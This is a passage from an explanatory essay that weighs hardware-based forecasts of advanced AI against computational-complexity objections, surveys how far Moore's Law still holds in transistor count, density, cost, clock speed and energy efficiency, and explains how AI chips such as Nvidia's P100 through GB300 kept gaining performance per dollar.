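Hardware and method are also less separate than Armstrong's complaint suggests. One of his commenters argues that if computers had stayed at the level of the 1970s, the right algorithm would probably have needed too much computing power to experiment with, even if someone had thought of it. An experiment that takes a year on one machine takes about nine hours on a machine a thousand times faster, so researchers can try an idea, see it fail and try another on the same day. This helps explain Sutton's observation that general methods overtook hand-built ones as computers improved.

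Growth in computing power makes the fourth premise, that someone will find the method, more plausible but doesn't prove it. Nobody knows how many experiments the search requires, and researchers with faster computers still have to work out what to try next.

Some defenders of the hardware argument go further and say that the method already exists. One commenter points to AIXItl, a theoretical agent that searches through possible programs, and argues that enough hardware would make even this design intelligent. But there are 2^n programs that are n bits long, so each doubling of compute lengthens the programs one can search by only one bit. A millionfold increase in compute, or about 20 doublings, adds about 20 bits. Another commenter replies in the same thread that the visible universe probably doesn't contain enough computing power to run such an agent usefully.

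### Hard problems and diminishing returns

Critics have made a more general version of this objection using computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Doubling the length of a list slightly more than doubles the work of sorting it. But for many planning and scheduling problems, the work required by known exact methods grows exponentially, so a vast increase in computing power lets a machine solve only slightly larger cases. Ramez Naam, a writer and technologist, and Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, have both used such results to argue that AI will run into limits.

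In Naam's simple model, designing a mind of intelligence n takes n² units of effort. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70% of the designer's own intelligence, so repeated self-improvement could not continue. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the designer could produce an equally intelligent AI by copying itself. He adds that Naam assumes a fixed supply of computing power, although a capable AI or its owners could obtain more.

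Branwen breaks the wider complexity argument into steps and attacks most of them. The results it relies on usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases. In practice people accept good approximations, and the cases they meet are often easier. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the traveling salesman problem, is a standard hard problem. Yet programs have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities, and for 1.9 million cities they have found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Complexity theory also doesn't account for how fast a particular machine runs, and human brains face the same hard problems. A small advantage can also have large effects when it decides a contest or builds up over many decisions.

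The best evidence for diminishing returns comes from chess. In a 2018 post, CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton University, showed that the ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. It argued that designing better machines might follow the same pattern, in which case there would be no intelligence explosion.

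Gains that slow don't have to stop short of human level, however. If ability grows with the logarithm of compute, and compute doubles every D years, then after t years

gain in ability = c × t / D

where c is the gain from one doubling. Steady progress of this kind eventually passes any fixed level, as chess programs showed. Branwen compares Komodo, the top program of 2016, with the highest rating that the world champion Magnus Carlsen ever reached. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94%. Diminishing returns become a serious obstacle when compute slows down too. If total growth can't exceed 6.25-fold, only 2.6 doublings remain, and ability can rise by no more than 2.6 times c.

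### A trend that people keep going

Some critics see no fixed ceiling on computing power but still reject the word "inevitable", because growth continues only while certain conditions hold. Bostrom, for example, holds that a posthuman future depends partly on current trends continuing. The blogger nostalgebraist raised a related objection to Cotra's report. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought the whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's Law would continue indefinitely. If it did, computers would obviously become powerful enough eventually, even if the method were to simulate 500 million years of evolution.

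Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first. But continued growth in compute is a less safe assumption than that one. A major meteor strike in any given decade is very unlikely whatever people do, whereas growth in compute slows as soon as buyers stop raising their budgets fast enough. At the recent pace of improvement in price-performance, a thousandfold rise in new capacity would require about 50 times as much annual spending. Factories would also have to supply the chips, and governments would have to allow the data centers.

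Societies may also restrain a technology without planning to. Modis suggests that the environmentalists who fought nuclear energy in the 1980s may have been reacting to its excessive rate of growth rather than to nuclear energy itself. Yudkowsky argued to Kurzweil at a talk around 2004 that Moore's Law depends on human thinking, so it made little sense to extend the same curve for decades past the point when machines could think faster than people. He expected progress to speed up then.

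Yudkowsky is the clearest example of a critic who rejects hardware-based forecasts but still expects advanced AI. In 2021 he expected it sooner than Cotra did. Brains show that the problem has a solution, knowledge of how to solve it accumulates, and researchers who find the current approach too slow will look for a faster one. He considered it a safe bet that people would eventually succeed, but thought that even experts might have no more than two years' warning.

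## How far Moore's Law still holds

The number of transistors on the largest chips is still rising at close to the pace Moore forecast in 1975. Clock speeds stopped rising at anything like that rate twenty years ago, and the cost per transistor has probably stopped falling with the newest manufacturing processes.

### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's 1965 forecast began with a curve of costs. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reasoned that each component gets cheaper as a circuit holds more of them, because they share one piece of silicon and one package. Beyond a certain size the saving reverses. A larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, so the yield (the share of circuits that work) drops:

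cost per component = cost of making one circuit / (number of components × yield)

If a manufacturer goes from 50 components per circuit to 100 without spending more on each circuit, each component costs half as much. But if the yield also falls from 80% to 30%, each component in a working circuit costs a third more than before.

The chip size with the lowest cost per component was about ten components in 1962, as Moore recalled in his *1995 SPIE Speech*, and 50 in 1965. Manufacturing was improving, so he expected it to reach 1,000 components by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965. He based this projection on only five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*.

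Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had made components about 32 times denser. Together these gave a factor of 640, which left a factor of about 100 for what he called "cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components. By 1975 the densest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, and Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. The 640-fold gain from the other two factors fits that forecast fairly well, since over 16 years it amounts to a doubling every 1.7 years.

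The two-year law is therefore a correction Moore made when one source of growth ran out. Mollick's (2006) historical study finds praise for the law, such as "the only stable ruler" for companies to rely on, hard to reconcile with its record. The industry also helped the forecast come true. The Chipletter explains that chipmakers and their suppliers used it as a timetable, so each firm could prepare for the improvements it expected the others to deliver. Sales of better chips then paid for the next round of research and factories.

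### Transistors per chip

The newest long-run evidence covers central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. At an industry conference in October 2026, Jonathan Koomey, who researches the energy use of computing, compared the average number of transistors on a CPU in each year from 1975 to 2025 with a line that doubles every two years. He used the geometric mean, which stops a few giant chips from dominating the average. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) concludes that Moore's Law is "definitely slowing".

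The data come from a public database of CPUs and graphics processors that he and colleagues at MIT released on November 17, 2026. Koomey (2026), in *MIT processor database just released*, says that the database builds on earlier collections from Stanford and elsewhere, and that an article about it was still under review at a journal.

The largest chips have stayed closer to the forecast. Intel's 4004, the first single-chip microprocessor, had 2,300 transistors in 1971, according to *CPU DB* by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues. The online encyclopedia Surf Wiki lists 184 billion for Apple's M3 Ultra of 2025. Between those two chips, the count doubled every 2.06 years on average. Doubling exactly every two years would have given about 310 billion, so the M3 Ultra has about 60% of the forecast number.

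These results are compatible because a record and an average can grow at different rates. The average also depends on which processors the database includes, and it falls in a year with many small, cheap designs. The record's long-run growth rate can fail to reflect a recent slowdown, because it is based mostly on half a century of earlier growth.

The M3 Ultra also gets its total by joining two dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. If each die holds half the transistors, one die has about 30% of the forecast number. Nvidia's B100, an AI chip from 2024, likewise reaches 208 billion transistors with two dies of 104 billion each. Each of those dies is already about the largest that a lithography machine can print onto the wafer in one step. Nvidia's H100, announced two years earlier, had 80 billion transistors on a single die, so the count per die grew by 30% while the count per product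 grew 2.6-fold.

The transistor count can go much higher because there is no agreed definition of "chip". Surf Wiki also lists a 2020 processor that occupies most of a wafer and has 2.6 trillion transistors, and a 2022 memory module that stacks sixteen dies and has 5.3 trillion. Combining dies makes a product more capable, but it doesn't make the transistors smaller or cheaper.

### Transistors per unit area

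Density shows the slowdown more clearly, because a manufacturer can't raise it by adding silicon. *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası*, an article about the industry's long-term plans on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, reports that the density of logic (the circuits that calculate rather than store data) grew by about 50% a year from 1998 to 2010, and much more slowly since. At 50% a year, density doubles every 1.7 years.

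The name of a manufacturing process, such as "5 nm", once referred to a length on the chip, but it no longer does. The Chipletter cites an industry roadmap in which neighboring transistor gates on a 5-nanometer chip are 48 nanometers apart and the finest wires are 36 nanometers apart.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of N3E, a version of its 3-nanometer process, in late 2023. It put N3E's logic density at about 1.6 times that of its 5-nanometer process from 2020, a rate at which logic density doubles about every five years. TSMC's 2-nanometer process, N2, entered production in late 2025. The company claims N2 is at least 15% denser than N3E on a chip that mixes logic, memory and analog circuits. At 15% every two years, density would take about ten years to double.

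TSMC's next announced steps are also small. It gives a density gain of 7% to 10% for A16 over an improved version of N2, and a logic density gain of just over 20% for A14, which it plans to produce in 2028. Kressel, an investor and former electronics researcher, similarly reports in the OECD essay *The end of Moore's Law?* that industry sources expect density to double over the next ten years.

On-chip memory has shrunk even less. Processors keep the data they need most urgently in static random-access memory, or SRAM, which usually takes six transistors to store one bit. The smallest such cell occupies 0.021 square micrometers in both TSMC's 5-nanometer process and its later 3-nanometer process, N3E, although logic became 1.6 times denser between the two. N2, the next generation, increased memory density by roughly a tenth.

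One reason is that the transistors in a memory cell have to be closely matched. Small random differences between them can make the cell lose its bit, and these matter more as the transistors shrink. Engineers have also already packed the memory cell about as tightly as it will go, while logic designers can still save area by rearranging circuits and wires.

A chip that contains both kinds of circuit gains less than the headline figure for logic. Suppose logic and SRAM each fill half of a chip made on the 5-nanometer process. Moving it to N3E shrinks the logic half by a factor of 1.6 and leaves the memory half unchanged:

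new area = 0.5 / 1.6 + 0.5 = 0.81

The whole chip becomes only about 1.23 times denser. With each further generation of this kind, memory takes up a larger share of the area and limits the overall density gain more.

The industry's long-term plans rely increasingly on building chips upward. DonanımHaber describes a roadmap from the Belgian research institute imec in which manufacturers start stacking the two complementary types of transistor in 2034 and introduce further processes until 2046. Narrower spacing between wires would make chips about 3.2 times denser, and stacking and closer coordination of design with manufacturing would raise the total gain to 10 or 12 times. If the whole gain arrives by 2046, density will double about every six years, which is much faster than TSMC's latest steps but about a third of the pace Moore forecast.

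IBM built a prototype of such a stacked design in 2026. The design doubles transistor density, according to the news site Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. A laboratory prototype doesn't show what the design would cost to manufacture or what share of the chips would work.

### Cost per transistor

Smaller transistors save money only if density rises faster than the price of a finished wafer. If the wafer price is multiplied by x and density by y, and the yield stays the same, then

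new cost per transistor = old cost × x / y

Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the chip research firm TechInsights, recalls that Moore expected his law to fail if the cost of a given area of silicon rose by more than 30%. When density doubled with each generation, a 30% rise still left the cost per transistor 35% lower (1.30 / 2 = 0.65). If density rises by only 15%, as in TSMC's step to N2, the same 30% rise makes each transistor cost 13% more (1.30 / 1.15 ≈ 1.13).

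In *Moore's Law broken?*, Hutcheson considers a milder case, in which inflation of 4% a year raises the price of a wafer by 8.2% over two years while density grows by only 7%. The cost per transistor then rises by about 1%, and he concludes that the classic version of the law is broken. But that increase comes entirely from inflation. Adjusted for inflation, the wafer's price has not changed, and each transistor costs about 6.5% less. Hutcheson adds that 8.2% is optimistic because it leaves out the growing complexity of manufacturing. If the extra steps raise a wafer's real price by more than 7%, each transistor becomes more expensive in real terms too.

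Kressel notes that a single transistor sold for one dollar in 1960, while a chip with a billion of them now costs under three dollars. The price per transistor has therefore halved about 28 times in roughly 60 years, or about once every two years, before adjusting for inflation. However, he writes that production costs per transistor are now starting to rise on the most advanced processes, because printing such fine patterns takes special light sources, repeated exposures and extremely precise equipment. Only chips that need the highest performance and sell in large numbers justify the expense.

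Slower growth in transistor density also raises the factory cost per transistor. The Chipletter describes a companion to Moore's Law, often called Rock's Law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. When density doubled every two years, it quadrupled in four, so the cost of building and equipping a factory fell by half per transistor, assuming the same number of wafers. If density doubles only every ten years, it grows 1.32-fold in four years, and the factory cost per transistor rises by about half.

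There is good but indirect evidence that transistors made on the newest processes have stopped getting cheaper. Foundries (companies that manufacture chips for others) negotiate wafer prices in private, so nobody outside the industry can say exactly when this happened. imec's *Is Moore's law dead?* claims only that smaller chips are no longer always cheaper.

Falling cost per transistor is the meaning of Moore's Law that matters most to the inevitability argument, because it used to raise performance per dollar almost automatically. The performance per dollar of AI chips has kept rising since then, but mostly for other reasons.

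### Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. The 4004 ran at up to 740,000 steps per second, or 740 kilohertz, according to Danowitz and colleagues. By late 2004 Intel was selling a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,100 times as fast, so clock speed had doubled every 2.7 years on average. Twenty years later Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts. At that rate, clock speed would take more than 25 years to double.

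Clock speeds stalled because of heat. Moore had asked in 1965 whether tens of thousands of components on one chip would overheat, and answered that smaller components could run faster for the same power per unit of area. In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues set out how to achieve this. The power that a transistor uses in switching is

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

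where capacitance is the amount of charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k and reduce the voltage by the same factor, capacitance falls by k and frequency can rise by k. Power per transistor then falls by k². Since k² times as many transistors now fit in the same area, the chip produces as much heat as before. With k = 1.4, a new generation offers twice as many transistors, each running 40% faster, for the same power.

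The rule works only as long as voltage keeps falling. If voltage stays fixed, a smaller transistor running at a higher frequency uses as much power as the old one, so twice as many in the same area produce twice the heat.

Voltage stopped falling because a transistor never turns off completely. It conducts when the voltage on its gate, the electrode that controls it, rises above a threshold. Below the threshold an energy barrier blocks the current, but electrons have a spread of energies because of heat, and a few always have enough to cross. At room temperature, cutting this leakage to a tenth requires lowering the gate voltage by at least

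(kT / q) × ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (unrelated to the shrink factor above), T is the temperature and q is the charge of an electron. None of these depends on the size of the transistor, so making it smaller doesn't help.

When the supply voltage falls, the threshold voltage has to fall too, or the transistors switch slowly. But each 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold increases leakage tenfold. Early chips leaked so little that designers could ignore the increase. By about 2005 leakage had become a large part of a processor's power consumption, and supply voltages stayed near one volt. Electrons were also tunneling through the gate's insulating layer, which had become only a few atoms thick.

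Dennard scaling could not have lasted much longer in any case. If voltage had kept falling by a factor of 1.4 every two years from one volt in 2005, it would have reached about 30 millivolts by 2025. A swing that small changes a transistor's current by less than a factor of ten, but a useful switch must carry many thousands of times more current when on than when off.

Since clock frequency could no longer rise much, designers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip. A program benefits from the added cores only if programmers can divide its work into parts that run at the same time, so ordinary software no longer speeds up automatically with each new generation of chips.

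### What newer manufacturing adds

Engineers can't remove the 60-millivolt limit from a conventional transistor, but they can get closer to it and reduce other losses. In older transistors, the gate lay on top of the channel that carries the current. As channels got shorter, the gate lost control of the parts furthest from it, and current leaked there. From about 2011, manufacturers stood the channel upright as a fin and wrapped the gate around three of its sides. Gate-all-around transistors divide the channel into thin horizontal sheets and surround each one with the gate. Better control allows shorter channels and slightly lower voltages.

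TSMC introduced this design with its N2 process. According to *Половин век чиповете се подчиняваха на Закона на Мур за чиповете*, an article in the Bulgarian business publication Money.bg, N2 makes circuits 10% to 15% faster at the same power, or cuts power by 25% to 30% at the same speed. By comparison, under Dennard scaling, the energy needed to switch a transistor fell by about 65% each generation.

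Backside power delivery moves a chip's power wires to its underside. In earlier designs, they share the top side with the signal wires, and both have become more crowded with each generation. Separating them leaves more room for signal wires and allows thicker power wires, which lose less voltage on the way to the transistors. Intel's 18A process uses the technique, and TSMC plans to use it in A16. The technique mainly improves speed and power efficiency, which is why A16 improves density so little.

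Newer lithography machines print finer patterns. The smallest feature a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics collect. Extreme-ultraviolet machines use 13.5-nanometer light. The latest "high-NA" version uses the same wavelength but raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, so features can be 40% smaller in each direction. If everything on the chip shrank that much, density would rise 2.8-fold, but memory cells and electrical contacts are harder to shrink.

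The first high-NA machine, which Intel received, reportedly cost $275 million, according to The Chipletter. It prints only half the area per exposure that a conventional extreme-ultraviolet machine does, so a manufacturer that wants the largest dies has to join two patterns precisely or combine smaller dies in a package. Conventional machines can print the same fine features in several passes, so a chipmaker will buy a high-NA machine only if avoiding the extra steps saves more than the machine costs.

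### Energy per operation

Koomey also gave his name to a trend in energy efficiency. Koomey Analytics' *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* quotes the original finding that computations per unit of energy had doubled about every 18 months over six decades. Since 2000 they have doubled about every 2.7 years. Over ten years, the older rate improves efficiency 100-fold and the newer one 13-fold.

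Dennard's rule explains much of the change. Switching a transistor once takes energy proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Under full Dennard scaling, one generation with k = 1.4 cuts that energy to about a third. If a generation takes two years, efficiency doubles every 1.3 years. With voltage fixed, only the capacitance falls, and efficiency doubles every four years. The rate observed since 2000 lies between the two, which fits a period when voltage fell and then nearly stopped falling, while designers found savings elsewhere. The rule doesn't explain the whole trend, since Koomey's data start in the 1940s, when computers ran on vacuum tubes.

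Physics sets a minimum for this measure. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

kT × ln 2 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

of heat at room temperature. Today's chips use less than a million times that minimum, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026). If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, a millionfold improvement would take about 54 years.

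Silicon chips of the present kind will probably stop improving long before then. The Landauer limit covers only the energy needed to erase a bit, but a real chip also uses energy to charge the wires between its transistors and needs signals strong enough to stand out reliably from thermal noise. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* that CMOS, the technology behind nearly all processors, can become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient than it was in late 2023. At the recent pace, it would reach the lower figure around 2039 and the higher one, though 20 times greater, around 2051.

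In theory, computers can avoid even the Landauer limit, because it applies only when they discard information. A computer that adds 3 and 5 normally keeps the 8 and discards the numbers that produced it. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* describes how the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a machine could keep enough information to reverse the calculation, copy out the answer, and then run backward to recover the energy instead of releasing it as heat. Nobody has yet built a reversible computer that competes with ordinary processors.

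### How Huang and Gelsinger could disagree

In September 2022 Jensen Huang said Moore's Law was dead, and within days Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, called it "alive and well". The Chipletter presents the contradiction as a puzzle. Experts had been predicting the law's end for so long that Mark Bohr, an Intel engineer, joked that it was always ten years away.

Huang was answering complaints about the price of Nvidia's new graphics cards. He argued that wafers had become much more expensive and that customers could no longer expect the same performance for half the money every year or two. Gelsinger was talking instead about how many transistors Intel could fit into one package, which may contain many dies. He expected the number to rise from about 100 billion to a trillion by 2030.

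Both statements can be true, because a company can put ten times as many transistors in a package while the cost per transistor stays the same. Both statements also suited their speakers' businesses, since Nvidia had to justify higher prices and Intel wanted other companies to pay it to manufacture their chips.

Huang's statement fits the evidence on cost reasonably well, but Gelsinger's needs more qualification. His target of a tenfold increase in eight years means doubling every 2.4 years, somewhat slower than Moore's forecast. Intel's *Press Kit* also defines the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", but a package that holds more dies needs more silicon and more assembly. By the end of 2023, according to Money.bg, Gelsinger said that the golden age of Moore's Law was over and that doubling now took closer to three years. That pace gives a tenfold increase in ten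 years, compared with 32-fold at Moore's.

| Measure | Historical rate | When it changed | Latest figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubled about every 2 years | Gradual slowdown in CPU data to 2025 | 184 billion in the largest consumer processor, on two dies | Continues more slowly, with help from joined dies |
| Logic density | Rose about 50% a year, 1998–2010 | After 2010 | About 1.6-fold from TSMC's 5 nm process to N3E; just over 20% planned from N2 to A14 | Still rising, far below Moore's pace |
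| On-chip memory density | Rose with each new process | After the 5 nm process of 2020 | No gain at N3E, roughly a tenth at N2 | Nearly stalled |
| Cost per transistor | Halved about every 2 years | No exact date, because wafer prices are private | Flat or rising on the newest processes | Probably over for leading chips |
| Clock speed | Doubled about every 2.7 years, 1971–2004 | About 2005 | 6.2 GHz in short bursts | Over |
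| Energy per operation | Halved about every 1.5 years until 2000 | After 2000 | Halves about every 2.7 years | Continues more slowly, with perhaps 50 to 1,000 times left in CMOS |

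## Why AI chips kept improving as transistors slowed

Nvidia's P100, a data-center chip from 2016, had 15.3 billion transistors. The GB300, from 2025, has 208 billion, about 14 times as many, but it can do 118 times as much arithmetic per second on numbers of the same length. Most of the gain beyond the added transistors came from circuits built for the kind of arithmetic that AI uses most. Designers also shortened the numbers those circuits work with, which raises the peak rate another sixfold.

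### Circuits for multiplying matrices

Training or running a modern AI model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations but only 2n² input numbers, so the chip uses each number n times. A general-purpose processor gains little from this regularity because it has to fetch instructions, decode them and move numbers in and out of temporary storage, which can use far more energy than the arithmetic. A circuit that only multiplies matrices performs these steps once for a whole block of operations.

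Nvidia's chips began as graphics processing units, or GPUs, which have many small cores working in parallel. Each core can multiply two numbers and add a third in one clock cycle. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits called Tensor Cores. The first version multiplied two four-by-four grids of numbers and added a third grid, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps per cycle. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia chips released since 2007. It finds that Tensor Cores, together with the 16-bit arithmetic Nvidia introduced in 2016, raised peak 16-bit performance about tenfold.

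Specialization was already valuable by the end of that decade. Khan (2020) estimated that running an AI application on older AI chips or general-purpose chips cost tens to thousands of times as much as running it on the latest AI chips.

Scientists who run physical simulations have lost out, because they often need 64-bit numbers. The 64-bit performance of Nvidia's best chip each year peaked with the H100 in 2022, then fell as Nvidia used the chip space for other circuits. By 2025, the best chip from its rival AMD could do about 63 times as many 64-bit operations per second as Nvidia's.

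### Shorter numbers

A 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits and a 16-bit one about three. AI models tolerate coarse rounding because each result adds up many products, and much of the rounding error cancels. Shorter numbers take up less memory, move faster and need smaller multipliers, so halving their length usually doubles a chip's peak rate.

Nvidia introduced 16-bit arithmetic with the P100, an 8-bit format for AI with the H100 and a 4-bit one with the Blackwell generation. Four bits allow only 16 combinations. In Nvidia's format the positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and each small group of numbers shares a scale factor that moves this range up or down. Developers can run many trained models in 4 bits with little loss of quality, but training usually needs more bits for at least part of the work.

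The GB300's 4-bit rate is 1,400 times the P100's 32-bit rate, but the two chips are doing different work. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, claims that GPU performance grows rapidly. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize it because its figures also mix precisions, switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. The resulting growth estimate is nearly double theirs.

### From the P100 to the GB300

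Nvidia's specifications allow a rough breakdown of the gain between the two chips. Strictly, the GB300 is a board that joins GPUs to a conventional processor, but the figures here are for one GPU. The B300 is nearly the same GPU for ordinary servers.

| Source of gain | P100 (2016) | GB300 (2025) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 610 mm² | About 1,600 mm², on two dies | 2.6 |
| Transistors per mm² | 25 million | About 130 million | 5.2 |
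| Clock speed | 1.5 GHz | About 1.9 GHz | 1.3 |
| Operations per transistor per cycle | | | 6.7 |
| **16-bit operations per second** | **21 trillion** | **2,500 trillion** | **118** |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | | 5,000 trillion | 2 |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit | | 15,000 trillion | 3 |
| **Highest rate in any format from 16 bits down** | **21 trillion** | **15,000 trillion** | **About 700** |

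The figure for operations per transistor is the 118-fold gain divided by the three factors above it, and it mostly reflects the Tensor Cores. The GB300's area is estimated from the largest die a lithography machine can print, so the split between area and density is also approximate.

Denser transistors contributed nearly as much as specialized circuits did. Density rose 5.2-fold in nine years, doubling about every 3.8 years, much more slowly than Moore forecast. The step from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers tripled the peak rate instead of doubling it, because Nvidia gave the GB300 extra capacity for 4-bit work.

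Nvidia had to join two dies to get more silicon into one chip. It had put two GPUs on one board before, but the connection between them was slow. Blackwell's two dies exchange data fast enough to work as a single processor.

Power also rose, from 300 watts to as much as 1,400. It has no row of its own because it raises performance only by letting a manufacturer run more silicon at a higher clock speed. At 16 bits, performance per watt rose about 25-fold, doubling roughly every two years.

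The GB300 also costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after inflation, according to the Epoch AI figures given earlier. The number of transistors per dollar therefore rose only about 2.5-fold in nine years. Each transistor did 8.7 times as much 16-bit work per second (the 6.7 in the table multiplied by the gain in clock speed), so

16-bit performance per dollar = 2.5 × 8.7 ≈ 21 times higher

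Cheaper transistors were thus the smaller part of the gain in price-performance.

### What a dollar buys

Two chips are weak evidence of a trend. In August 2026 Epoch AI published a broader estimate based on the sales and prices of 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. It covers the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 and measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement.

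On this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years, with a range of 1.4 to 2.3. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers were mostly choosing between versions of the same H100 generation. It then rose to roughly a doubling each year as they moved to Blackwell chips.

Average performance per dollar had almost stopped rising again by the end of 2025. Blackwell chips made up 79% of spending in the last quarter, so switching to them could add little more, and the average rose by less than 3% from the quarter before. The estimate therefore covers one change of generation and parts of the periods of slow growth on either side. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year.

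Epoch AI lowers the price it uses for the H100 and H200 from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, but it keeps the price of every other chip constant, which misses later discounts. Its prices cover only the chips, although buyers also need servers and networks.

For chips that Google and Amazon designed for their own data centers, Epoch AI counts what the companies paid their suppliers, without the margin an outside buyer would pay. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much. Part of the TPU's lead over the GB300 exists because the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit.

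Del Sozzo and colleagues found a similar rate over a much longer period. In their data, 16-bit performance per dollar rose about 41% a year between 2007 and 2025, doubling roughly every two years. They used launch prices without adjusting for inflation, and on that basis Epoch AI's figure is 45%. The methods also differ because Del Sozzo and colleagues count each Nvidia model once, regardless of how many Nvidia sold, and use 32-bit rates for chips from before 2016, so their trend includes a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit performance.

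In the same study, performance per chip grew 62% a year, faster than performance per dollar, because launch prices rose 15% a year. For the best chip of each year, performance rose 69% a year and price rose 23%. Studies that covered a wider range of devices found that 16-bit performance grew more slowly, by 26 to 37 percentage points. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that those studies gave too much weight to chips few people use and counted Tensor Cores separately from other circuits.

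### When memory sets the pace

All these figures are about peak arithmetic, which a chip reaches only if its memory can deliver numbers fast enough:

actual rate = the smaller of peak rate and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Bandwidth is how much data memory can deliver per second. A language model generates one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If each weight is one byte, the chip does about two operations per byte it reads, a multiplication and an addition. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100's bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes per second, enough for about 6.7 trillion operations per second. The chip's 8-bit peak is about 2,000 trillion operations per second, so it runs at about 0.3% of its peak when serving a single user.

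Operators avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, because reading the weights once can then produce a token for each user. An H100 needs about 300 simultaneous requests to reach its peak. But the chip also stores intermediate results for everything the model has processed in each conversation. Users can't share these results as they do the weights, and in long conversations the results fill the memory.

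Memory bandwidth has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Since 2016 AI chips have used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and placed next to the processor. HBM gave Nvidia's chips more than twice the bandwidth of the previous generation. Even so, bandwidth rose only about 11-fold from the P100 to the GB300, compared with 118-fold for 16-bit arithmetic speed.

Nvidia's H200 shows how much memory matters, because it differs from the H100 only in having 43% more memory bandwidth and 76% more capacity. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much text as the H100 with one widely used model. The gain can exceed the rise in bandwidth because the larger memory also lets the chip handle more requests at once.

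The problem is worse for AI agents, programs that work through long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once (inference means running a trained model). According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

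*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Epoch AI's estimate that the total computing capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year, with a 90% range of 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold. Epoch AI compared all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Each modeled request has 262,000 tokens of earlier material in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, so the result depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic.

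By this index, one GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s, although its peak 8-bit performance is only about 2.5 times that of one H200. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak computing capacity by mid-2026 but 73% of its estimated capacity for agents. These figures come from a model that doesn't account for how mature a chip's software is. When Epoch AI checked them against Kimi K3, a large language model, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output.

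The performance gap between two chips depends heavily on the job. When the research firm SemiAnalysis tested versions of the smaller Kimi K2 with prompts of fixed length, a B300 produced 2.5 times as many tokens per second as an H200, but its cost per token was only about a quarter lower. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, which replays real coding sessions by agents, a GB200 produced 116 times as many tokens as an H200.

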